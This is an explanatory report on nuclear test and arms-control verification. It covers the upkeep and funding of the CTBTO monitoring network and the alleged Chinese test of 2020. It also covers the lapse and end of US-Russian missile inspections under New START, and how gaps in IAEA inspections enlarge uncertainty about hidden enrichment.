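The complete network will have 321 stations of four types (Pérez Campos, 2025, *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*). Of these, 170 are seismic stations, which measure vibrations in the ground. Fifty primary seismic stations send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones send it on request. Sound carries so far under water that 11 hydroacoustic stations are enough for the oceans. Sixty infrasound stations pick up sound in the air too low for people to hear. The remaining 80 are radionuclide stations, which filter the air for radioactive particles. Half are also meant to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground explosion.

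Operators of a seismic station can work out how far away an underground explosion was without knowing when it happened. They measure the gap between the arrival of its pressure waves, which travel through the rock at about 8 km per second, and its slower shear waves, which travel at about 4.5 km per second. Each kilometre adds 1/4.5 − 1/8, or about 0.097 seconds, to the gap, so a 70-second gap means the explosion was about 720 km away. This puts it somewhere on a circle around the station, and the circles from three stations cross near a single point.

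Satellite, cellular and internet links carry the readings to the data centre in Vienna almost immediately. Software there groups signals from different stations into likely events. In 2025 the signatories' technical experts approved a new program for this step, NET-VISA, which uses probability to find the set of events that best explains the whole network's readings. Analysts correct its results and publish a bulletin, which goes to the signatories' national data centres with the raw data.

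Each government, not the CTBTO, decides whether an event was a nuclear test. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, whereas an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so the two usually produce different mixtures of seismic waves. But a large chemical explosion looks much like a small nuclear one on a seismometer. Radioactive xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear, if enough of it escapes and the wind carries it to a station. Analysts then use weather models to trace the gas back to where it might have come from. They also have to rule out civilian nuclear plants, which release xenon every day, as the source. The CTBTO has been running three movable detectors in Japan to measure this background.

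### What North Korea's tests showed

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). After the February 2013 test, a station at Takasaki, Japan, also picked up radioactive xenon, but not until 55 days later.

This is good evidence that the network works, but North Korea announced its tests and made no known attempt to muffle them. According to Floyd, the network can generally detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. A country that wanted to hide a test would try to stay below that level.

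### Stations reaching the end of their lives

The CTBTO built many of its stations around the same time, and after about 25 years of continuous service, many are wearing out together. *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment* (Perez Campos and Grobbelaar, 2025), by two CTBTO specialists, places 36 percent of the stations in the recapitalization (replacement) stage. Spare parts for the older equipment are running low, and some manufacturers may leave the business because few other customers need automatic xenon detectors.

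In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 recapitalization projects and completed 13. If 307 facilities each lasted 25 years, it would need to renew about 12 a year. The 13 completed projects renewed fewer than 13 whole stations, because some replaced only part of a station and two were at the same site, Wake Island in the Pacific. At 13 stations a year, a backlog of 36 percent, or about 110 stations, would take more than eight years to clear, and more stations would join it in the meantime.

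The network already shows signs of decay. In 2025 the CTBTO made urgent purchases for 14 stations that had stopped meeting their requirements or were about to. One of them was the radionuclide station at Takasaki that had detected the North Korean xenon.

The communications links were also available only 96.6 percent of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5 percent, so an average link was down for about 12 days instead of two. Most of the gap came from long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations, including recapitalization work. Without those stations, the figure was 99.6 percent. These percentages measure only the links, so a station with a broken sensor could still have a perfect connection.

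### Why the CTBTO does not run equipment until it breaks

Running every station until something fails would save money at first. If equipment lasts 27 years instead of 25, the average yearly cost of replacing it falls by about 7 percent. Suppose each failure then takes a station offline for six months while someone orders the part, ships it and gets it through customs. That is less than 2 percent of the 27 years, which might seem acceptable given the savings.

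Stations of the same age, or in similarly harsh surroundings, could fail at the same time and leave a whole region poorly covered. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar therefore advise against running equipment until it fails, which would risk long periods with no data. They also warn that delaying repairs could send costs out of control.

The specialists' strategy covers the twenty years from 2026. They divided each station into its main components and estimated how long each would last, using manufacturers' figures, two decades of failure records and reports from station operators. The CTBTO can use these estimates to replace parts before they are likely to fail. It gives priority to parts that fail often or would put a station out of action for a long time, and it keeps sturdy parts beyond their planned lives.

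A less obvious risk is that the network would locate events less precisely. With fewer working stations, analysts have less data for locating an explosion, so the area where it might have happened gets bigger. Specialists want to keep that area below 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows a team to inspect on the ground.

### Paying for the replacements

The CTBTO gave its members detailed cost estimates in 2025. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar say the estimates suggest a "critical funding gap" but do not give its size.

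The CTBTO spent about $158 million in 2025, including $23.5 million from a capital investment fund. Its 2026 budget is $139.3 million, counting one euro as one dollar, which members have frozen without adjusting for inflation. Members also let it keep $12.4 million of an earlier $26.1 million cash surplus, and set aside $9.9 million of that to keep the stations running.

Such a surplus is no substitute for regular funding, and members are paying their dues more slowly. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected about 84 percent of that year's assessed contributions, down from about 94 to 95 percent a year earlier. If total dues roughly equaled the budget, members still owed about $22 million, more than twice the surplus money they had set aside for the stations.

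### A damaged cable at Diego Garcia

Underwater stations are especially difficult to repair. The main cable connecting the underwater microphones to the shore at the northern part of hydroacoustic station HA8, on the Indian Ocean island of Diego Garcia, needs repair.

In 2025 CTBTO engineers tested the cable from the shore, checked the receiving equipment on the island, ordered a new section and inspected a ship that might do the work. They planned the repair for 2026. The contract contributed to unusually high purchasing of $96 million in 2025, more than two-thirds of the annual budget. The world has only 11 hydroacoustic stations, so few others can cover for one that fails.

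The CTBTO is developing a modular design that would let crews repair individual underwater parts in place. The design is not ready for use, but the organisation expects it could lower the cost of future repairs.

### The stations that host countries must maintain

The treaty makes host countries pay to run and maintain the 120 auxiliary seismic stations. This was a reasonable way to save money where a country already had a good national earthquake network, but it has worked badly for poorer hosts without one. *International collaboration for sustaining CTBTO International Monitoring System auxiliary seismic stations* (Sundod, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes old equipment, harsh surroundings and national budgets too small to deal with either.

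Donations from Italy and the European Union helped two stations in Indonesia start sending data again in 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025). The CTBTO also bought new equipment for stations in Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines. These repairs keep the stations running, but the same problem will return when the new equipment wears out if governments that cannot pay are still responsible for the cost.

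### Inspections that nobody can request

If the sensor data leave doubt about whether an event was a nuclear test, the treaty allows a member state to request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council would have to approve it. But the council will not exist until the treaty takes effect, so nobody can receive or approve a request at present.

An inspection team would begin by flying over the area and recording anything unusual. On the ground, it would set up seismometers to detect aftershocks, scan for radiation and measure how well the ground conducts electricity, which can reveal hidden structures. It would also look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion hit calcium in the rock. The gas has a half-life of 35 days, so the team would have to arrive quickly.

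The CTBTO practises all this in large exercises. Sri Lanka was due to host the latest one but pulled out in February 2025, and Namibia took over. The exercise was scheduled to run from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Teams based in the coastal town of Swakopmund searched about 900 square kilometres for sites the organisers had planted (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026; the sum is in Namibian dollars).

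It was only the third exercise of its kind, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Twelve years is a long gap for people who have never carried out a real inspection. The CTBTO tries to maintain their skills through courses and a yearly refresher, and its surrogate inspectors must pass two timed tests to stay on the list. The list had 140 people in 2025, and another 96 were in training.

Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025) quotes Floyd as saying that an inspection would give "a clear, shared account for all to see". An exercise can test whether the equipment arrives and the methods work, but not how well inspectors would do against a government with something to hide. Namibia invited the teams in, but in 1991 Iraq kept inspectors waiting at the gate while trucks left from the back.

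### Russia and the United States back away from the ban

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. It remains a signatory, which puts it in the same legal position as the United States.

In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the order was hard to interpret. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads, and it already tests them all the time without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests and others missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

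Experts told Losey (2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States has more to lose than most from such a race because it already has extensive data from its earlier tests.

So far the political retreat from the treaty has not disrupted the monitoring stations. In 2025 the CTBTO trained Russian station operators at Dubna, near Moscow, and was renovating three Russian stations. It certified a new Chinese infrasound station the same year and the last American one in 2026. Governments that no longer want to be bound by the ban may still want the data, and they would lose their say over the network if they left.

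### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the US under secretary of state for arms control accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (DiNanno 2026). The United States said China had hidden it by "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground chamber. The air in the chamber cushions the blast, so less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock.

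Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details eleven days later. A CTBTO monitoring station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that China denied the accusation.

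In a statement the same day, Floyd (2026) said the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500 tonnes at which it can identify a test. The coordinates he gave are about 60 km apart. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion, but the two accounts may be compatible because analysts can locate such weak signals only roughly.

A standard formula for explosions in hard rock is magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT). By this formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes, but this is only a rough guide because the formula comes from much larger explosions. In 1966 an American test in a salt cavern produced signals about 70 times weaker than normal. If China had achieved the same reduction, the yield could have been almost 400 tonnes. The reading is therefore compatible with a significant hidden test, a tiny explosion or a small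 earthquake.

By mid-February no other government had confirmed the American claim, although it matched earlier suspicions among independent experts, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). The claim remains unproven on the public record, though the United States may have evidence it has not released.

An inspection soon after the event might have cleared up the doubt. By the time of the accusation, more than five years later, the argon-37 would have decayed to almost nothing, so even if the treaty had been in force, a country would have had to request an inspection much earlier.

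The accusation has become part of the argument over testing. DiNanno mentioned Trump's order just before discussing the alleged Chinese tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. If the United States takes "on an equal basis" in that order to include tests that the network cannot identify, it could use one disputed signal as a reason to resume testing.

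The United States has also looked for other ways to check for nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the administration was pushing for reciprocal nuclear site visits with China. Such visits could serve some of the same purposes as the treaty's inspections, but only for the two countries that agreed to them.

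### Whether tsunami warnings can keep the network alive

Most of the time there are no nuclear tests to detect, and the stations record earthquakes, volcanoes and whales. By the end of 2025, 22 countries had agreements with the CTBTO to use its data for tsunami warnings. Pérez Campos cites these uses as one reason to fund the network. They also give governments that doubt the treaty will ever take effect a practical reason to maintain their stations. The two repaired stations in Indonesia, for example, also help the country's tsunami warning system.

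But this support is weakest for the radionuclide stations, which made up ten of the 14 stations that needed urgent purchases in 2025. Their data are useful for atmospheric research, but a government worried about tsunamis has little reason to pay for a xenon detector. If money for disaster warning kept the seismometers running while the radionuclide stations deteriorated, the network could still locate a suspicious explosion but often couldn't prove that it was nuclear.

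The network has grown for thirty years without a treaty in force, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it cannot last without one. Ratification would not guarantee its funding either, since the IAEA has had binding safeguards agreements for decades and still suffers from frozen budgets and late payments. The missing ratifications do clearly prevent inspection.

Until the treaty takes effect, the network depends on governments continuing to pay for something they officially regard as preparation. Dues fell in 2025 while replacement costs were growing. A few more years like that would most likely leave more stations out of service for months, starting with those whose hosts cannot afford repairs, rather than shut down the whole network.

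## 1988–2026: Missile inspections between the United States and Russia lapse, return and end

Nobody can yet request an inspection under the test ban treaty, but American and Russian missile inspectors visited bases in each other's countries in most years from 1988 to 2020, under three successive treaties. They have made no visits since March 2020.

### The INF Treaty: a permanent ban with 13 years of inspections

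The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took effect in June 1988. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and had no end date. Within three years the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The treaty then gave inspectors ten more years to check that nobody was keeping or rebuilding any. It also cut the number of short-notice visits in steps, from 20 a year to 15 and then 10. The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, as planned.

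This plan was reasonable if the main danger was that one side would hide some of its old missiles, but it was less suited to a new missile developed years later. After 2001 each side could check the ban only with satellites and other intelligence, and could raise complaints in a joint commission.

In 2014 the Obama administration concluded that Russia was violating the treaty (Schneider 2022, *Trust Without Verification*). The United States later identified the missile as the 9M729. American officials said that Russia had first tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and then over short distances from a mobile one. Together, the tests implied that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia replied that the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres. It displayed one in January 2019, but American officials stayed away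 and argued that nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at it. The United States left the treaty that August.

Inspections might not have settled this dispute. INF inspectors could visit only places on the treaty's lists, and the American objection to the display would have applied to inspections too. But inspectors might have established where the missile was and how many Russia had. Without inspections, the United States had to rely on secret intelligence that it could show its allies but was reluctant to publish, so the public argument was mostly an American accusation and a Russian denial.

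One group of American inspectors stayed in Russia after their INF mandate ended in 2001. Since 1988, Americans had lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and checked what left it. They could stay because a second treaty, START I, which limited long-range missiles, included its own right to monitor the factory. They left in December 2009, when START I expired.

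### Sixteen months between START I and New START

START I ended on 5 December 2009, while its successor was still under negotiation. Each side could inspect the other again from 6 April 2011, 16 months later, and the first American team reached Russia a week after that, according to the US State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011).

Negotiations took only the first four of these months, ending when the two presidents signed New START on 8 April 2010. Ratification took another ten months. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) recounts that a group of Republican senators held out for a long-term plan to modernise American nuclear weapons, and that the Obama administration responded with a spending plan of $85 billion over five years. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. The treaty took effect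 in February 2011, but inspections could not begin for another 60 days.

Very little replaced the inspections when START I lapsed. The two governments promised to keep working together in the spirit of the treaty. They still had their satellites, and an older agreement required them to warn each other of missile launches. A 2002 treaty limited each side to 2,200 deployed warheads, but it had no verification rules of its own. General Chilton warned Congress in June 2010 that without New START "we have no insight into what they're doing". He exaggerated a little, because the United States could still observe silos and submarines by satellite.

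The lapse seems to have done no lasting damage, probably because it was short and both governments wanted it to end. But some checks never returned. New START did not provide for inspectors at the Votkinsk factory, although Russia had to give notice when new missiles left it. Schneider regards this loss as serious, because mobile missiles are the hardest to count once they leave the factory.

### What each side declared under New START

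New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The last limit kept either side from storing hundreds of spare launchers and bringing them into service quickly. Wan's *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control* gives the figures that both sides declared when the treaty took effect and in September 2022, the date of Russia's last declaration.

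| | Limit | Russia, Feb. 2011 | Russia, Sept. 2022 | US, Feb. 2011 | US, Sept. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 | 1,537 | 1,549 | 1,800 | 1,420 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 521 | 540 | 882 | 659 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 865 | 759 | 1,124 | 800 |

Russia was already below the warhead limit in 2011, so the United States made most of the cuts. Russia's last declaration was one warhead below the limit, which became important once inspections had stopped.

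Both sides exchanged a full database every March and September. The database would fill about 100 pages, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026). It gave the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base and the national totals. Between these exchanges, they sent each other about 2,000 notifications a year through special offices in Washington and Moscow.

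Because each missile had its own number, inspectors could check Russia's notifications and the database against the missiles they found. If Russia moved missile 123 from a base to a repair plant, it had to notify the United States, which updated its copy of the database. If American inspectors later found missile 123 still at the base, they would have known the notification was false. If they found a missile whose number was not on the base's list, Russia would have had to explain where it came from.

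### How inspectors counted warheads

The ten yearly inspections at bases were called Type One, and the eight at other sites were called Type Two. Inspectors counted warheads during Type One inspections. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the procedure.

When inspectors arrived at a missile or submarine base, the host told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the host had to let them see how many warheads it carried. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The two sides had even agreed on the inspectors' equipment, which included flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?*.

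Inspectors could check at most ten missiles a year this way. Suppose Russia had 500 missiles, put one extra warhead on 50 of them and still declared the old numbers. If inspectors chose missiles effectively at random, their chance of picking at least one of the 50 within a year would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. After two years it would be about 88 percent. But if Russia cheated on only five missiles, the chance within a year would be less than 10 percent. Inspections could therefore deter large-scale cheating, but were unlikely to catch a few extra warheads.

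START I had used a simpler method, which assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Counting launchers therefore gave an upper limit on warheads. If a type counted as ten warheads and satellites showed 50 launchers, the total was 500, even if some missiles carried fewer. Under New START, the same 50 missiles might carry anything from 50 to 500 warheads, and each side declared the actual number.

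Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, said that her team had replaced the old counting rules with inspections that confirmed the declared numbers. Schneider, a former Pentagon official and a critic of the treaty, replied that without inspectors this left New START worse than the treaties of the 1970s, which had counting rules that satellites could check. Both were right, because the new method was more accurate with inspectors but gave the parties much less information without them. The treaty was therefore more vulnerable to a lapse in inspections than its predecessor had been.

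Inspections continued without a lapse for nine years. Each side carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Arms Control Association reported a total of 252 by February 2018. By February 2023 the total was 328, and the two sides had exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. Since no inspections took place after March 2020, the two countries must have used at least 90 percent of the inspections the treaty allowed up to then.

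### The pause of March 2020

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to stop inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Data exchanges and notifications continued.

The treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2021. The first Trump administration had tried to bring China into a three-way agreement, then offered Russia a short extension in return for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. On 3 February, Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to use the one extension the treaty allowed, for the full five years.

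The extension did not bring inspectors back. Talks about restarting inspections began in mid-2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, but the two sides could not agree on terms. Schneider found that the State Department's 2021 report on the treaty did not mention the lapse in inspections. In 2022 the department certified that Russia was complying with the treaty, although Americans had not counted a Russian warhead for two years.

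Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States broke off talks on future arms control. But both sides continued to exchange New START data, and in April Russia gave the required notice before it tested its new heavy missile, the Sarmat.

### Russia refuses to restart inspections

In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause. In August it announced that it intended to conduct an inspection, and Russia responded by declaring all its sites temporarily exempt.

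Russia relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol that allowed temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty" (quoted in dfnc.ru's *Temporary Measures*). The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) justified the exemption by saying that normal flights between the two countries had stopped, American allies had closed their airspace to aircraft carrying Russian inspectors, and countries along the route had tightened their visa rules. Russia argued that American inspectors faced none of these obstacles, so a restart would give the United States an unfair advantage. It also cited the 120,000 new COVID-19 cases the United States was recording every day.

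The United States replied that sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming and that it was ready to receive them. It also argued that the exemption clause was meant for specific problems at specific sites. The American reading is more convincing, because the right to inspect would be worth little if a party could exempt every site at once for reasons unrelated to any of them.

Russia's travel problems were probably real, but it made little effort to solve them. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission was due to discuss restarting inspections in Cairo in late November, but Russia postponed the meeting at the last minute. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, gave both technical and political reasons and said that arms control was not "immune" to world events, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia then refused to set a new date.

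On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to hold the commission meeting. It did not accuse Russia of having too many weapons.

### Suspension and the American response

Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. It accused the United States of a "material breach" and argued that American hostility was a "fundamental change of circumstances". International law recognises both as possible grounds for suspending a treaty. Putin said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if France and Britain joined arms-control talks.

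Russia's complaint about a breach had some substance. To meet the limits, the United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers so that they no longer counted as nuclear, and Russia had objected to its methods since at least 2018. The United States rejected the complaint. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen these tubes after 1 March 2026, so the tube conversions were evidently reversible. The commission was a suitable place to discuss the dispute, but Russia was refusing to attend.

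The argument from changed circumstances is weaker. Relations had collapsed mainly because Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the treaty's limits and checks were most useful to both countries when they distrusted each other.

The United States called the suspension invalid and responded in stages, according to the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). On 30 March 2023 it withheld its half-yearly database, although it published its national totals in May. From 1 June it also stopped sending notifications and flight-test data, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and cancelled the standing flight clearances for their aircraft.

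American officials described these steps as reversible and intended to bring Russia back into compliance. The steps gave Russia a reason to comply, since it would otherwise lose information about American forces too. Russia did not return to compliance, and by the summer of 2023 the two countries were exchanging little more than the launch warnings required by the separate 1988 agreement.

### Whether the pause made suspension easier

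The pause probably made it easier for Russia to refuse inspections in August 2022, but there is less reason to think it led to the suspension.

When the United States asked to resume inspections, no American team had been to a Russian base for more than two years. Russia could therefore present its refusal as an extension of a health measure that both sides had accepted, instead of having to turn away inspectors who were coming every few weeks, and it did mention COVID-19. Notices of inspection had been routine in 2019, but Ryabkov said this one "looked like an outright provocation", according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022).

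Schneider suspected that the United States had given Russia "a de facto veto" over restarting inspections, because in 2022 the State Department was still discussing the conditions with Moscow. Russia had no legal veto, since the United States could end the pause by declining to renew it, as it did in June 2022. But inspectors could not enter a Russian base without Russian escorts, so a restart needed Russia's cooperation.

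The data exchanges are the best evidence that the pause in inspections did not cause the suspension. The two sides never paused the exchanges, yet Russia ended them in February 2023 as part of the suspension. Since Russia was willing to end twelve years of unbroken data exchange, it would probably have stopped inspections too, even if they had resumed in 2021.

A fixed restart date could still have helped. If the two presidents had attached one to the extension, for example 1 July 2021, each side might have made up to 18 inspections before the invasion of Ukraine. The United States would have had warhead counts from 2021 rather than early 2020 to compare with later declarations. Russia would also have had to stop inspections that were already under way, which would have been harder to explain as a temporary measure. However, a new wave of infections could have led both sides to postpone the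 date.

The five-year extension produced no inspections. It did preserve two more years of data exchange and, as far as anyone can tell, five more years in which both sides stayed near or below the limits.

### What satellites can see and what only inspectors could

The State Department reported in 2025 that, even without inspectors or Russian data, it had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it also reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

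Satellites can still monitor silos, submarines and heavy bombers well. They also have a fair chance of detecting a large increase in deployed warheads, because crews would have to take hundreds of warheads out of storage, open silos and bring submarines into port. But Russia last declared 1,549 deployed warheads, so two more under a nose cone would have put it over the limit, and no satellite could have detected them.

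Inspectors might not have noticed two extra warheads either. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about Russia's numbers. But they would have given the United States an official figure for each base that it could check, and Russia would have risked being caught if it gave a false one.

Schneider thinks Russia may have added far more than a few warheads. In 2022 he argued that it had had time to load hundreds, perhaps more than a thousand. He also cited a Russian general's claim to have 400 land-based missiles on duty, when Russia's declarations left room for only about 300. His evidence is mostly public statements by Russian officials and state media, who have reasons to exaggerate. The State Department's later finding, which drew on secret intelligence, is evidence against large-scale cheating but not against a small excess.

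The United States is also losing people who know how to inspect. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that experienced inspectors used to teach the next generation, but "that train has been broken now". He also expects intelligence estimates of Russian forces to become less precise. If the estimated range for Russia's deployed warheads widened from between 1,500 and 1,600 to between 1,400 and 2,000, for example, military planners would probably prepare for 2,000 and request enough money to do so.

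When New START expired, its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites ended too. If an early-warning satellite suddenly stopped working, analysts would have more reason to suspect an attack.

### The last offer and the expiry

New START could not be extended a second time, so the two sides had five years from 2021 to agree on a replacement. Each set conditions that the other would not meet. In September 2022 a White House spokesperson said resuming inspections was "the first step" towards talks on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia wanted the United States to change its policy on Ukraine first.

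On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for one year after it expired, if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or data. Trump said it sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." The United States had still not replied formally when the treaty ended on 5 February. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

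The American reasons for letting the treaty lapse were mostly about what it left out. It did not cover short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, or some of Russia's newer systems, and it did not limit China. "Only two blocks out of six were captured by treaty," the State Department official Christopher Yeaw said, according to RFE/RL, counting the long-range and short-range forces of the three countries separately. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) added that the treaty had constrained the United States while Russia violated it.

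Yeaw was describing drift, in which the treaty's limits on American and Russian long-range forces had come to cover less of what worried Washington. This was a reason to negotiate a broader treaty, but it did not explain why the United States should give up the existing limits first. A one-year freeze would have kept two of Yeaw's six blocks under some restraint while diplomats worked on the others.

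A better objection to Putin's offer was that nobody could verify Russia's compliance. Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and may at times have been slightly above it, and the United States would have had to trust Russia not to add many more. But the United States had faced the same uncertainty since 2023 and had concluded that any excess was small. It also had enough spare warheads to respond if Russia broke its word.

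### Since February 2026

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. The American administration called for talks that would include China. China refused to take part "at this stage", because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

Each side has continued to blame the other. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva said the treaty had lapsed because the United States wanted to be free to expand its deployed forces, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. Seven weeks later, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long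 time once they started (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met for 80 minutes and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Reuters reported that they set no timetable for it. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, with France and Britain, have had such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. In early December there were still no negotiations.

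Neither the United States nor Russia appears to have announced exceeding the old limits. Outsiders would find a small increase hard to confirm, because neither country declares its numbers any more. Both arsenals could grow quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could load hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles onto its bombers within days or weeks. It could also add about 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, but this would take many months because each boat has to return to port. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and it could also arm its bombers. If both countries loaded everything they could, each arsenal would nearly double, although the federation considers this very unlikely.

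Experts disagree about who would gain from such a race. Gottemoeller warned the Senate in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading extra warheads. The European Leadership Network's analysis suggests that the United States could eventually add more. Both may be right, because Russia could be faster at first even if the United States has room for more warheads.

Inspectors would not return soon even if the two governments began serious talks now. New START took nearly a year to negotiate, ten months to ratify and two more to put into practice. At the same pace, talks starting in December 2026 would lead to the first inspection around the end of 2028, more than eight years after the last one.

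## 2002–2026: Inspectors lose access in North Korea and Iran

IAEA inspectors who return to a country after a long absence have to account for all of its nuclear material, including anything moved or processed while they were away. American inspectors would have an easier task if they returned to a Russian missile base in 2028, because they could pick a missile and count its warheads as they did in 2020.

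### Why a later visit cannot fill a gap

Continuity of knowledge saves inspectors from starting again at every visit. Once they have measured a container of uranium and sealed it, they only need to check the seal next time. If a camera covers the only door of a storeroom, they can review the pictures instead of measuring everything inside.

After a gap in this record, a new visit shows what is in the storeroom that day, but not what left it in the meantime. Inspectors then have to piece together a new baseline, a starting inventory they can trust, from operating logs, purchase records, interviews and estimates.

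Centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it, are especially hard to trace. A workshop can make them without handling any uranium, so swipe samples won't reveal the work. A few hundred of them also fit in an ordinary industrial building.

Suppose a country has 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when it shuts inspectors out. Its workshops can make up to 100 centrifuges a month, but nobody outside knows whether they are making any. Suppose also that 300 centrifuges fed with natural uranium produce about 1 kg of 60 percent uranium a month, and that each new machine starts running in a hidden plant the month after it is built. In the worst case, the plant has no machines in the first month, 100 in the second and 200 in the third, so after n months it has produced n(n − 1)/6 kg.

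| Months without inspectors | Possible hidden centrifuges | Possible stock of 60 percent uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 kg |
| 6 | 0 to 600 | 400 to 405 kg |
| 12 | 0 to 1,200 | 400 to 422 kg |
| 24 | 0 to 2,400 | 400 to 492 kg |
| 36 | 0 to 3,600 | 400 to 610 kg |

The uncertainty grows slowly at first, then much faster, because both the number of possible machines and their possible running time increase. About 42 kg of this uranium contains one significant quantity, so the range exceeds one possible bomb in the 17th month and reaches five after three years. If the hidden plant started with uranium already enriched to 5 percent, it would produce this material several times faster.

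If inspectors return after two years and find the 400 kg where they left it, they still cannot rule out another 92 kg elsewhere. Documents could narrow the range. For example, if purchase records show that the country bought enough carbon fibre for at most 50 centrifuges a month, the upper limit falls from 492 to 446 kg. But inspectors would have to trust that the records were complete. South Africa earned that trust in 1993 by cooperating, which a government that has thrown inspectors out may not do.

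### North Korea leaves the treaty

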